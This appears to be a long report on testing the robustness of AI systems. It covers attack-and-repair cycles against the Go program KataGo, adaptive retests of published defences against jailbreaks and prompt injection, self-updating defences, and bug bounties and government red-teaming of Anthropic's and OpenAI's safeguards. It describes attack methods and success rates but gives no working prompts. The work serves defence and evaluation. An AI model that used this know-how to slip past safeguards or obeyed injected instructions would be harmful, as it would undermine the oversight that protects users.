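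Most of the successful attacks were versions of the same ring trick, with rings of different sizes and different stones inside. A person who can defend against one can defend against nearly all of them, but each variation was apparently new to KataGo's network. One exception, the adversary that won 91 percent at 512 visits, got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from recapturing. Because older networks were still available, Wu could examine them and found that they misjudged such positions too, so the repairs probably hadn't created this weakness.

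### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Wu devoted only a tiny part of KataGo's training to the problem, so a more determined defence might have done better. Tseng and colleagues tried one, starting from the 2022 network. They retrained it with 18 percent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. When its results stopped improving, they froze the network and trained the adversary against it. They ran this cycle nine times.

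Each repair worked against the attack it was meant for, and the final network could also beat all the earlier adversaries. But the ninth adversary won 59 percent of games against that final network at 4,096 visits. The network had also become slightly worse at ordinary Go, losing 66 percent of games to the unrepaired 2022 version when both used 4,096 visits.

In rounds five, six and eight, the adversaries did poorly whenever KataGo used 16 visits or more, so a developer could have announced that the repairs worked. But Tseng and colleagues had kept those versions of KataGo, and the ninth adversary later beat all of them, even at 4,096 visits. The researchers think the earlier adversaries had got stuck improving the first trick they found. Without the saved versions, it would have been hard to tell whether the earlier attacks failed because the defence was strong or because the attacker was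 unlucky.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries against the final network without using any of the intermediate versions. These won 81 and 91 percent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 and 5 percent at 4,096. If they had been the only retests, the network would have looked fairly safe at 4,096 visits, even though the ninth adversary won most of its games there. A retest gives better evidence than a replay, but a single failed retest is weak evidence that a network is safe, especially when the result depends so much on where the attacker's training starts.

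The repairs also took much less computing time than the attacks. Over the nine rounds, retraining KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The fourth repair took only 8 GPU-days, and the attack that followed took 1,195. A developer with a limited budget will therefore be tempted to keep repairing the system and replaying old attacks rather than search for new ones.

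### Attack cost as a measure of robustness

None of the repairs made KataGo unbeatable, but they may have increased the computing needed to beat it. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the least computing needed to train an adversary that wins a chosen share of games while using no more computing per move than its victim. Dividing this amount by the computing used to train the victim gives a percentage, like those in the table.

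The compute needed to find a successful attack is a more useful measure than whether any attack exists, since in a game as complicated as Go one almost certainly does. But an experiment can only give an upper limit on robustness. If an attack takes 3,671 GPU-days, the network's robustness is at most 3,671 GPU-days, and a cleverer attacker might need only 300. The limit can also fall without any change to the network when someone invents a better method. For example, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a way to find, without training an adversary, situations in which a game-playing program fails.

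There is decent evidence that the repairs made attacks need more computing. After 1,206 GPU-days of training, the first cyclic adversary was winning 94 percent of games at 4,096 visits. One of the two later adversaries started from an early checkpoint of the first and trained against the network from the nine rounds. After 1,401 GPU-days in total, it was winning 4 percent at 4,096 visits and had stopped improving. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, also reports that attacks on the defended networks needed more computing than attacks on the undefended one. The repairs helped much less at low search: the same later adversary was winning over 60 percent of games at 256 visits after only about 500 GPU-days of training.

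Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that with far more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo could come to require too much compute. From the trend in their results, they roughly guessed that a 90 percent win rate at 4,096 visits against the May 2023 network would take about 10,000 GPU-days. But Tseng and colleagues reached 75 percent against the May 2024 network, which had been through much more of this training, by training an existing adversary for only 293 more GPU-days. The networks and win rates differ, so the guess may still have been right for the May 2023 network, but it would have been a bad guide to the safety of the May 2024 one.

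The adversaries also provide a little evidence about update rights. One that beat the December 2023 network took 1,098 extra GPU-days to train, and the team kept switching its opponent to KataGo's latest checkpoint over several months. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network started from the same place, trained against that one fixed version, and took 293. It also did better against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, winning 35 percent of games to the first adversary's 27. Changing versions might have slowed the first adversary down, although Tseng and colleagues suspect that it had also happened on an attack that was hard to improve. Routine updates didn't stop it. An update that responded to the attack during training might have worked better, and they suggest studying such defences.

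Tseng and colleagues skipped the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024, because their software would have needed more work to run them. KataGo was still releasing new versions in 2025. No one seems to have published a new attack on these later networks, so it isn't clear whether they would resist one.

### Is Go unusual?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. One suspected cause was the convolutional network, which analyses small areas of the board and combines the results. Wu theorised that such a network goes around a ring repeatedly, counting the same empty points several times, and so greatly overestimates how safe the ring is. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* compared retraining the network to squeezing a balloon, because the weakness would only move elsewhere.

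Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program from scratch on a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program lost 78 percent of games to an adapted version of the old cyclic adversary at 65,536 visits, where they estimate that it played at about the level of the best humans. Adapting the adversary took 409 GPU-days, a large amount compared with the 563 used to train the program. Before this adaptation, the adversary had already won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits, although it had never played a program of this kind. Convolutions are therefore probably not the main cause of the vulnerability.

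That leaves self-play as a likely cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges. If so, the results might not apply to systems trained in other ways. Wang and colleagues suggest that some alternatives might be more robust, including AlphaStar's league, which has agents trained specifically to exploit other agents' weaknesses.

Go also makes attacks easy to automate. Every game ends with a clear result, so an adversary can learn from a million games without anyone checking them. By contrast, a tester who tries to get a virus from a chat assistant needs a way to check whether the code works. But a Go player can only place a stone or pass, while a user can type anything into a chat assistant. Tseng and colleagues expected Go to be one of the easier places to build a robust system, because players have so few choices and the programs are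 so much better than people.

The cycle of repair and renewed attack also occurs outside Go. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine-learning models, describes defences that stop one attack and then fall to a different one. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) finds that adaptive attacks on language models do far better than fixed ones. The win rates and costs may well be specific to KataGo, but a developer in any of these fields could be misled by replaying an old attack.

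## Twelve language-model defences tested again with larger budgets

Developers of language-model defences have also tended to test them by replaying known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, reports new tests of 12 published defences. Attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero.

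Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks. Others are meant to stop *prompt injection*, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads for its user, such as an email or a hotel review, and the model obeys them. The 12 defences work in four ways:

- *Extra wording in the prompt:* Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO.
- *Further training on examples of attacks:* Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
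- *A separate filter:* Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor.
- *A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about:* Data Sentinel and MELON.

The original tests were mostly *static*: the developers ran a fixed list of attacks written earlier. In an *adaptive* test, the attacker sees how the defence responds and tries something else. Nasr and colleagues left each defence as published and chose the attack method that seemed most likely to beat it. They used three kinds of automated attack and human attackers, and did not artificially limit the computing budget. They also checked successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker sometimes learns to fool the scoring program instead of the defence.

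### What the success rates measure

The attacks succeeded 98 percent of the time against RPO and 100 percent against Circuit Breakers. In both cases, success meant getting harmful content out of the model. They also succeeded 100 percent of the time against StruQ, where the attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase. Against Data Sentinel, the attackers made the model do a different task from the one its user had set, with over 80 percent accuracy, which is about what they could achieve with no defence. That figure measures how accurately the model did the attacker's task, not the share of attacks that worked.

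Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers can't be used to rank the defences, because the tasks, underlying models, attack methods and definitions of success differ.

The other eight defences are easier to compare. Nasr and colleagues tested them on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles simulated email, travel and workplace chat while an outsider tries to misdirect it. AgentDojo's static attacks had a reported success rate of 2 percent against MetaSecAlign, a specially trained model, but the adaptive search reached 96 percent. The table gives the results for the other seven defences, which developers can add to an existing model. The search could make up to 800 attempts per scenario. "Tasks done" is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

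| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks done | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini: tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 47% | 76% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 69% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 81% | 42% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 75% | 77% |
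| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 49% | 54% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 56% | 61% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 71% | 66% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who added any of these defences to it and ran the static test would have recorded a perfect score that was not due to the defence. The adaptive search succeeded against the undefended model in 75 percent of scenarios.

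PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but the agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues write that defences based on extra wording don't make the model more robust. Their figures for Gemini support this, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 75 to 47 percent without reducing the number of ordinary tasks completed. A gap that large over 80 scenarios is unlikely to be due to chance. Nasr and colleagues expect that attacks with a bigger budget would also succeed against GPT-5 Mini most of the time, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

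The study also left out defences that make the agent plan its actions before it reads any outside text. Against these, the attack would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, although such defences suit only some tasks. The study is therefore strong evidence against the 12 defences it covers, but much weaker evidence that no defence against prompt injection can work.

### People against the automated search

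The study also included a public competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants saw made-up names for the models and didn't know whether a defence was running. In 29 scenarios, the participants and the automated search attacked the same system. The search succeeded in 20 of these (69 percent), and in each of the 29 at least one participant succeeded.

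In the other nine scenarios, a developer relying on the search would have seen no successful attack after 800 attempts. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts, so a few hundred more probably wouldn't have changed the result. When a discovery curve flattens, the attacker may have run out of ideas while the system still has weaknesses.

The comparison favours people somewhat, because it counts hundreds of participants as one attacker and gives the search a single run. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 percent, and the search did better than the other two.

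### Why the strongest attacker matters

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should be judged by how it performs against the strongest attacker, who knows how it works and designs an attack around it. This is the usual standard in cryptography, where a claim of security covers every possible attacker with a stated amount of computing power. If a defence stops 99 of 100 known attacks, an attacker who can choose will use the one that works, so the average result across all 100 is a poor measure of the risk.

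*On Adaptive Attacks* (2020) had already retested published defences for image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. It found that no single strategy would have beaten them all, so each defence needed its own attack.

Keeping a defence's design secret can make it much harder to beat, but most attacks on MELON worked even without that knowledge. On another model, Llama 3.3, the search beat MELON in 76 percent of scenarios without any information about it and in 95 percent with a full description.

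### Effort and calendar time

The successful searches needed few attempts. In scenarios where the search succeeded, the median number of attempts before the first success ranged across defences from 13 to 46 on Gemini and from 38 to 110 on GPT-5 Mini. Adapting to the defence seems to have mattered more than a huge budget.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence for this in *AutoDojo*. They call the 12-defence study a valuable worst-case test, but one that others can't easily reproduce or scale up, because people often helped to create the attacks. Their attacker is fully automatic, has a small budget and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. It still raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from 0 to 28 percent on an older model, GPT-4o mini. Five defences had kept the static attack's success rate near zero on that model, but only one of them, Progent, also held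 against the adaptive attack. Progent restricts what the agent may do, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack.

An *effort budget* limits how much work an attacker can do, however long the access window is. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing models, records effort as queries, elapsed time and computing operations, and counts the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of using it. If each attempt takes a minute, a tester can make 800 in a row in about 13 hours. If the company allows only 50 attempts a day, the same search takes 16 days, which is longer than a two-week window. If a report gives only the length of that window, readers can't tell whether the tester could make 700 attempts or, without the daily limit, about 20,000.

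### Does a large budget overstate the risk?

Most attackers have neither a research team nor a cluster of processors. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) accept that static tests overestimate robustness but object to success rates that ignore the attacker's effort. If an attack breaks one model on the first attempt and another on the tenth, the success rate after ten attempts is 100 percent for both, although the second took ten times the effort. They propose measuring a model's *work factor*, the computing an attacker needs to break it, much as Tseng and colleagues did for KataGo. A defender could then aim to make attacks take more computing than they are worth to the attacker.

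In the experiments, one attack needed 20 times as much computing to reach a 50 percent success rate against a model with 7 billion parameters as against one with half a billion. Most of that difference is probably the computing needed to run the target model, which the measure includes, since the larger model is 14 times the size. The attacker probably needed only modestly more attempts, so the 20-fold increase does not show a large gain in safety.

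Real attackers are limited by more than computing power. They pay for access and risk being detected if they keep sending suspicious requests, which is partly why *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives competing attacks the same number of queries. The researchers in the 12-defence study did not risk losing their accounts.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether the defences work, not to measure how hard they are to break. They accept that a defence can rely on computational difficulty, as encryption does, if breaking it would take more computing than anyone has. But they don't think a defence should be trusted on that basis if it can be broken in a few days on ordinary graphics processors, or in 24 hours on a cluster.

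Ehghaghi and colleagues' own figures support this reply, at least for small models. Their most compute-intensive attack took 3 to 10 hours on one processor to work through 200 harmful requests, or about one to three minutes per request.

The objection is stronger for casual attackers. In one competition challenge, 11.1 percent of submissions succeeded against a version of Gemini without MELON and 0.4 percent with it. But against another version of Gemini, 23.8 percent succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3 percent without it. These rates are hard to interpret, since the prizes encouraged people who had already won to keep submitting shorter versions. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters can usefully block unsophisticated attacks. A company could fairly claim this for a filter, but not, on the same evidence, that the filter would stop a criminal willing to spend a weekend on it.

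### Defences that update themselves

The 12 defences stayed the same while the attackers adapted. In 2026, several research groups tested defences that also change. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes a defence that writes a rule after each successful attack and applies it to later requests, without retraining the model. *DARWIN* (2026) retrains a filter in alternating rounds with an attacker, and *GuardrailAgent* (2026) also takes in updates from outside sources. The update right in these systems allows automatic changes during an attack.

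Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, report some of the best results, with a system that also writes rules after successful attacks. An adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.8 percent of harmful requests, compared with 35.2 percent against the best fixed defence and 50 percent with no defence. But the attackers were existing programs with a fixed number of queries, and none was designed to exploit how the defence learns. Le and colleagues say the defence may do worse against attacks unlike those it has seen.

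They also measured how much continued updates contributed. On a different model, they stopped the updates after the first 100 harmful requests and let the attack continue. The attacker succeeded on 23.4 percent of requests with no defence, 13.4 percent with the frozen rules and 9.4 percent when the updates continued. Most of the benefit came from rules the system had learned before the updates stopped, and a tester could have evaluated those under an ordinary version freeze.

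The success rate of a self-updating defence also depends on how long the test lasts. Suppose a system has ten weaknesses, and each works once before the system repairs it. If attackers find all ten in 100 attempts, the success rate is 10 percent. If they make 1,000 attempts, the rate is 1 percent, even though they got the same ten harmful answers and the system is no safer. The number of successes before each repair and the harm each success could do would be more informative.

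### When both sides change

When the attacker and the defence are both learning, a falling attack success rate can mean that the defence is improving or that the attacker has stopped improving. *CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects by freezing one side at a time. Its system trains an agent to resist prompt injection while an attacker searches for new attacks.

| What could change | Attack success at the start | Attack success later |
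|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Only the defence | 40.4% | 4.5% after three rounds |
| Only the attacker | 27.3% | 66.2% |

The last row shows that the attacker could improve, so the fall to 3.2 percent wasn't just the result of a weak attacker. But that figure is for one defence against the attacker it trained with. When Yang and colleagues stopped updating the defence and tested it against two new sets of adaptive attacks, the attacks succeeded 8.1 and 12.4 percent of the time.

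A success rate can also stay flat while both sides improve. Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, trained attackers to hide security flaws in code and reviewers to find them. The attackers' success rate against the current reviewers stayed at around 14 percent throughout, but their success rate against frozen copies of the original reviewers rose from 19 to 37 percent. The reviewers' accuracy against the original attackers rose from 62 to 89 percent.

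Researchers comparing two self-updating defences need to test them against the same attacker. *CoER* (2026) does this with an attacker whose weights are frozen but which can still adapt its attacks during each attempt. Testing both defences on a shared list of old attacks is less reliable. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), one version of a self-updating defence did better than another on static attacks but worse on adaptive ones, which succeeded 12.1 percent of the time against it and 4.8 percent against the other.

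Earlier work on image classifiers is a reason for caution. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) retested nine defences that adjust themselves to each image. None was significantly better than a fixed defence, and four made the underlying classifier weaker. One defence's accuracy under attack was 3.7 percent in the retest, down from the 51 percent originally reported. Unlike the 2026 systems, these defences didn't learn from one attack to the next, but their complexity had made them hard to test properly.

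Updating can also make a defence worse for ordinary users. According to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), a self-updating filter facing an unfamiliar threat tends to err consistently in one direction, either blocking too much or missing too much. A filter that blocks everything unfamiliar would have a very low attack success rate, so testers also need to check whether it still allows harmless requests. An attacker may also be able to teach something false to a system that learns from what users send it. Le and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoned memories compromised self-updating agents in later sessions. A test that starts with an empty memory and ends after one session would miss such an attack.

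## Bug bounties and government red-teaming of AI safeguards

Companies that sell language models also invite outsiders to attack their safeguards, sometimes for prize money and sometimes under an agreement with a government. A *bug bounty* is an offer to pay people who find and report flaws. Netscape pioneered the idea for software in 1995, according to *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), and platforms such as HackerOne now connect companies with testers. When a tester reports a flaw, the company checks that it is real and has not already been reported, then pays the tester and repairs it.

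Much of the small print consists of access terms:

- *Dates* set the access window.
- *Scope* determines which products and which kinds of flaw count.
- *Version* clauses name the model that testers may attack, though often only by its product name.
- *Repair* is usually left to the company, which can change the system whenever it likes.
- *Confidentiality* clauses limit what testers can say about their findings.
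- *Disclosure deadlines* set how long a tester must wait before publishing a flaw, so that the company has time to repair it.
- *Legal protection* is a promise not to sue testers who follow the rules.

These clauses also limit what a lack of reports can prove. OpenAI's public safety bounty, for example, excludes jailbreaks and pays for hijacking an AI agent only if the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). A month without valid reports would be no evidence about jailbreaks, and very little about hijackings that work one time in five.

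### Anthropic's prototype and public demonstration

Anthropic has published detailed figures for tests of its *constitutional classifiers*, separate models that block harmful requests to its assistant, Claude, and harmful replies from it. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They are meant mainly to stop a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in some field. A novice trying to make a weapon would need many such answers.

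*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first trial, a two-month bug bounty on a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers submitted 113 reports, and Anthropic paid out $95,000. None of the reported methods got the model to answer all ten questions in even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

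One report seemed to succeed only because a fault in the surrounding software let part of a blocked answer through. Sharma and colleagues don't count it against the classifiers, which is fair for judging the classifiers alone, but it would have to count in a safety claim about the whole service.

The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 percent interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active tester, at an average of $20 an hour. Anthropic also paid in full for answers with half the detail, so testers had little reason to improve a method beyond that point. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people with stronger incentives might find more powerful attacks.

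The result is decent evidence that the prototype was hard to break, but Anthropic couldn't have sold it because it refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. Improved classifiers covering the same subjects refused about 1.7 percent. Another version, limited to chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. The bounty's testers never attacked either version. Sharma and colleagues tested the improved classifiers by replaying a tenth of the bounty's prompts, and the chemical weapons version with automatically generated attacks, of which it blocked over 95 percent. They distinguish between the systems in their paper, but a hasty reader could easily conclude that a system with a low refusal rate had survived thousands of hours of human attack.

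Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, before using the method in its products. Its blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their attacks universal and another borderline, and paid the four $55,000 in total.

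Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged throughout so that people could find jailbreaks for that particular set. The weakness found at the end of the week must have been there from the start. If Anthropic had stopped after five days, it could have announced a clean result after perhaps 2,600 hours of attack. The extra two days may not have been the only reason for the successes, because Anthropic offered no prize until 5 February, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to answer all eight questions and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak.

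The prototype withstood more hours of testing than the demonstration system, but that doesn't show it was stronger. If testers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they will find none in 4,720 hours about 28 percent of the time. The two tests also had different rules. An automatic grader marked each answer in the demonstration, while testers of the prototype mostly got one retry per report.

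Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier than a real attack, because criminals have no grader and because the company would normally investigate people who kept setting off the classifiers. Both points are fair, but criminals can also spend more than a week on an attack.

### Later versions of the classifiers

In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of newer, unreleased classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). The bounty ended on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4.

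*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares bounty results for four successive systems. It counts a flaw as high-risk if one method gets the system to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The last column shows the number of methods that got answers to all eight.

| System | Model it guarded | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks |
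|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production-grade | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The guarded model changed twice, but Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls the production-grade system "substantially more robust" and points out that nobody has found a universal jailbreak for it. But this system also had the fewest attempts. If it were exactly as weak as the last generation, 198,000 attempts would produce about one universal jailbreak on average, and none at all 32 percent of the time. The count of high-risk flaws is somewhat better evidence. At the last generation's rate, testers would have found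 3.7 on average, and one or none only 12 percent of the time. Compared with the two-stage system, there is no real evidence of improvement, since one or none would turn up 48 percent of the time at that system's rate. (These calculations treat attempts as independent, so they overstate the evidence.)

The bounty found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage system, and this result was more convincing. If universal jailbreaks had turned up at the same rate as in the last generation, there would have been only a 4 percent chance of finding none in 569,000 attempts. Yet expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in the system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty was therefore a reasonable guide to what bounty hunters could do, but it underestimated experts.

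Before the two-stage campaign, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with marking schemes, and raised the top prize to $35,000. These changes probably made the testers more effective, so the later systems may be better than the table suggests. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for methods that answered only some of the questions. This gave testers less reason to finish and report such methods, which could lower the count of high-risk flaws even if the defence was no stronger.

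Once a model is released, anyone can attack it without an invitation. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported in June that people had already bypassed the new model's restrictions on creating cyberattacks. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic disputed claims that someone had broken Fable 5's safeguards, saying that some of the outputs a researcher had shared didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already available in public. Even a claim that one jailbreak exists therefore needs checks on where the outputs came from and whether they reveal anything that isn't already public.

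Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that the security company 0DIN tried jailbreaks it already knew on Fable 5, and 11 worked. The counts for two earlier models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, were 130 and 91. The drop is real progress against known attacks, but much weaker evidence of progress against new ones. Hall calls 11 a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished, a risk for any tester that doesn't hold its own copy of the model.

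### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run a series of invitation-only bounties for universal jailbreaks that get its models to answer questions about biological threats. The table shows their published terms.

| Testing began | Model in scope | Questions | Top prize | Announced end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 | None |
| 16 September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 | None |
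| 28 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 | 27 July 2026 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Not stated | $50,000 | None (ongoing) |

None of these terms includes a version freeze. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) both say that the company had already deployed the model and was still strengthening its protections. "GPT-5 only" specifies the product to attack, but its safeguards could have changed between September and October, so a tester who failed in both months may have failed against two different systems.

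OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) specified the product more precisely, covering GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, a coding application. That makes a result easier to interpret but narrower. A clean result in Codex Desktop doesn't apply to ChatGPT if ChatGPT uses different filters.

This bounty also had a definite end. VPN Central's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* (2026) gives a start date of 28 April, so the access window was thirteen weeks. OpenAI accepted applicants on a rolling basis until 22 June, and someone who joined that day had five weeks. On 9 July, with 18 days left for GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) doubled the prize and announced that the bounty would become a permanent private programme for its newest models. The programme would then have no final deadline, but testers could still lose access to a particular model when OpenAI moved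 on to the next one.

The terms don't include the number of participants, how long they worked or what they found. Testers can't easily disclose this themselves, because a non-disclosure agreement covers all their prompts, findings and communications with OpenAI. There is good reason to keep secret any working method for extracting biological weapons information, but OpenAI could presumably publish totals without revealing one, as Anthropic did.

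The prizes also affect who tries. In the first three bounties, $25,000 went only to the first person with a universal jailbreak. A tester who thinks she has a 2 percent chance of being first can expect $500 on average, or $25 an hour for twenty hours' work. If she worked a hundred hours, that would fall to $5 an hour unless the extra work greatly improved her chances. She might take part anyway out of curiosity or for her reputation, but a bounty on these terms probably won't attract many people to a long search.

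### More time or new testers

Research on ordinary software bounties suggests that new testers help more than extra time. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. The rate of discovery usually peaked within weeks of launch and then fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. By that formula, the rate in week 16 is about a third of that in week 1.

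The total number of discoveries up to time t then grows as t^0.6, so doubling a programme's length yields about 52 percent more. Maillart and colleagues also found that discoveries grew as h^1.1, where h is the number of testers, so doubling h goes with about 114 percent more discoveries. They argue this is because each tester brings particular skills and habits of mind, makes the discoveries those are suited to, and then has much more trouble making others.

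This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of recruiting more testers. Software with many easy bugs attracts more testers, so the bugs may partly explain the number of testers. Reports also decline over time partly because testers leave for newer programmes, not only because the software runs out of bugs. In the simplest version of the analysis, each launch elsewhere was associated with a drop of just over one report a month for an existing programme. If a company could persuade its testers to stay, more time might uncover more bugs than the formula predicts.

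*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studies a Google programme that raised its top rewards by about 200 percent in July 2024. Over the next six months, the programme received 37 percent more bugs a month. The increase in high-value bugs came partly from veterans who turned to more serious flaws and partly from a few very productive newcomers, though the number of newcomers didn't rise. The study doesn't find definitive evidence that the new rewards caused the overall increase, but the pattern suggests that the quality of new testers matters more than their number.

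Universal jailbreaks may also take longer to find than typical software bugs. In Anthropic's demonstration, the discoveries came at the end of the week. Cunningham and colleagues report that the four universal jailbreaks of the last-generation system took an average of 27 hours each, by the testers' own estimates, and the one for the exchange classifier took 100. At ten hours a week, a tester would need almost three weeks to break the last-generation system and ten weeks to break the exchange classifier. The average participant in the demonstration spent about 11 hours. A company looking for universal jailbreaks should therefore both recruit new people and give each of them several weeks.

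Maillart and colleagues suggest steering testers towards the changed parts of a program after a major update, when it probably has new bugs. For an AI safeguard, that would mean retesting after each major repair.

### Government testers and rapid repair

The UK's AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have worked more closely with developers to test safeguards. CAISI is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under agreements NIST announced in 2024, it planned to evaluate OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

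OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the fastest repair. In July 2025, CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. Its testers first thought that the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they found a way to exploit them that worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker take over the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI reported this at once, and OpenAI repaired the flaws within one business day. If the testers had run out of time after their first analysis, they might have recorded the flaws as harmless.

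In its account, OpenAI does not mention a retest of that repair. But when the company worked with AISI on biological safeguards from May to August 2025, AISI repeatedly attacked prototypes, and OpenAI strengthened them between attacks. The two met about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product or how it enforced its policies, and others led it to train the classifiers further.

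AISI had much better access than a bounty hunter. It could use models without certain safeguards, switch off parts of the defence and read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI said that by the end, universal attacks on the full system were still possible, but that finding one took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

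OpenAI infers that a real attacker would probably get banned before finishing, which is plausible for someone with a single account. AISI's testers worked with the bans switched off, so they could count the flags an attack set off but couldn't measure how well the bans would stop someone who kept opening new accounts.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on several versions of its classifiers, before and after deployment. The testers could see the classifiers' scores. Anthropic says that it patched some flaws and restructured the whole defence because of one universal jailbreak, but does not say how long the repairs took. A redesign is more likely than a patch to stop related attacks, but it takes longer and leaves less of the earlier testing relevant to the new system. In a later round, the government testers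 used an automated system to turn a weaker attack into another universal jailbreak. Anthropic was still using that jailbreak to improve its safeguards when it published the account.

Most public evidence about these retests comes from the companies tested. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the work and the access but refers readers to the companies' blog posts for details, and NIST does the same.

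### Repairing during the test

Fixing flaws during a test is most justified when the product is already in use. CAISI had found a way to take over users' sessions, and OpenAI could not have justified leaving users exposed for a month to keep the tested version unchanged. Repeated rounds of testing can also find more flaws. Anthropic says that sustained work lets outside teams learn a system well enough to find complex flaws, and OpenAI thinks continuing partnerships can be more valuable than single evaluations before release.

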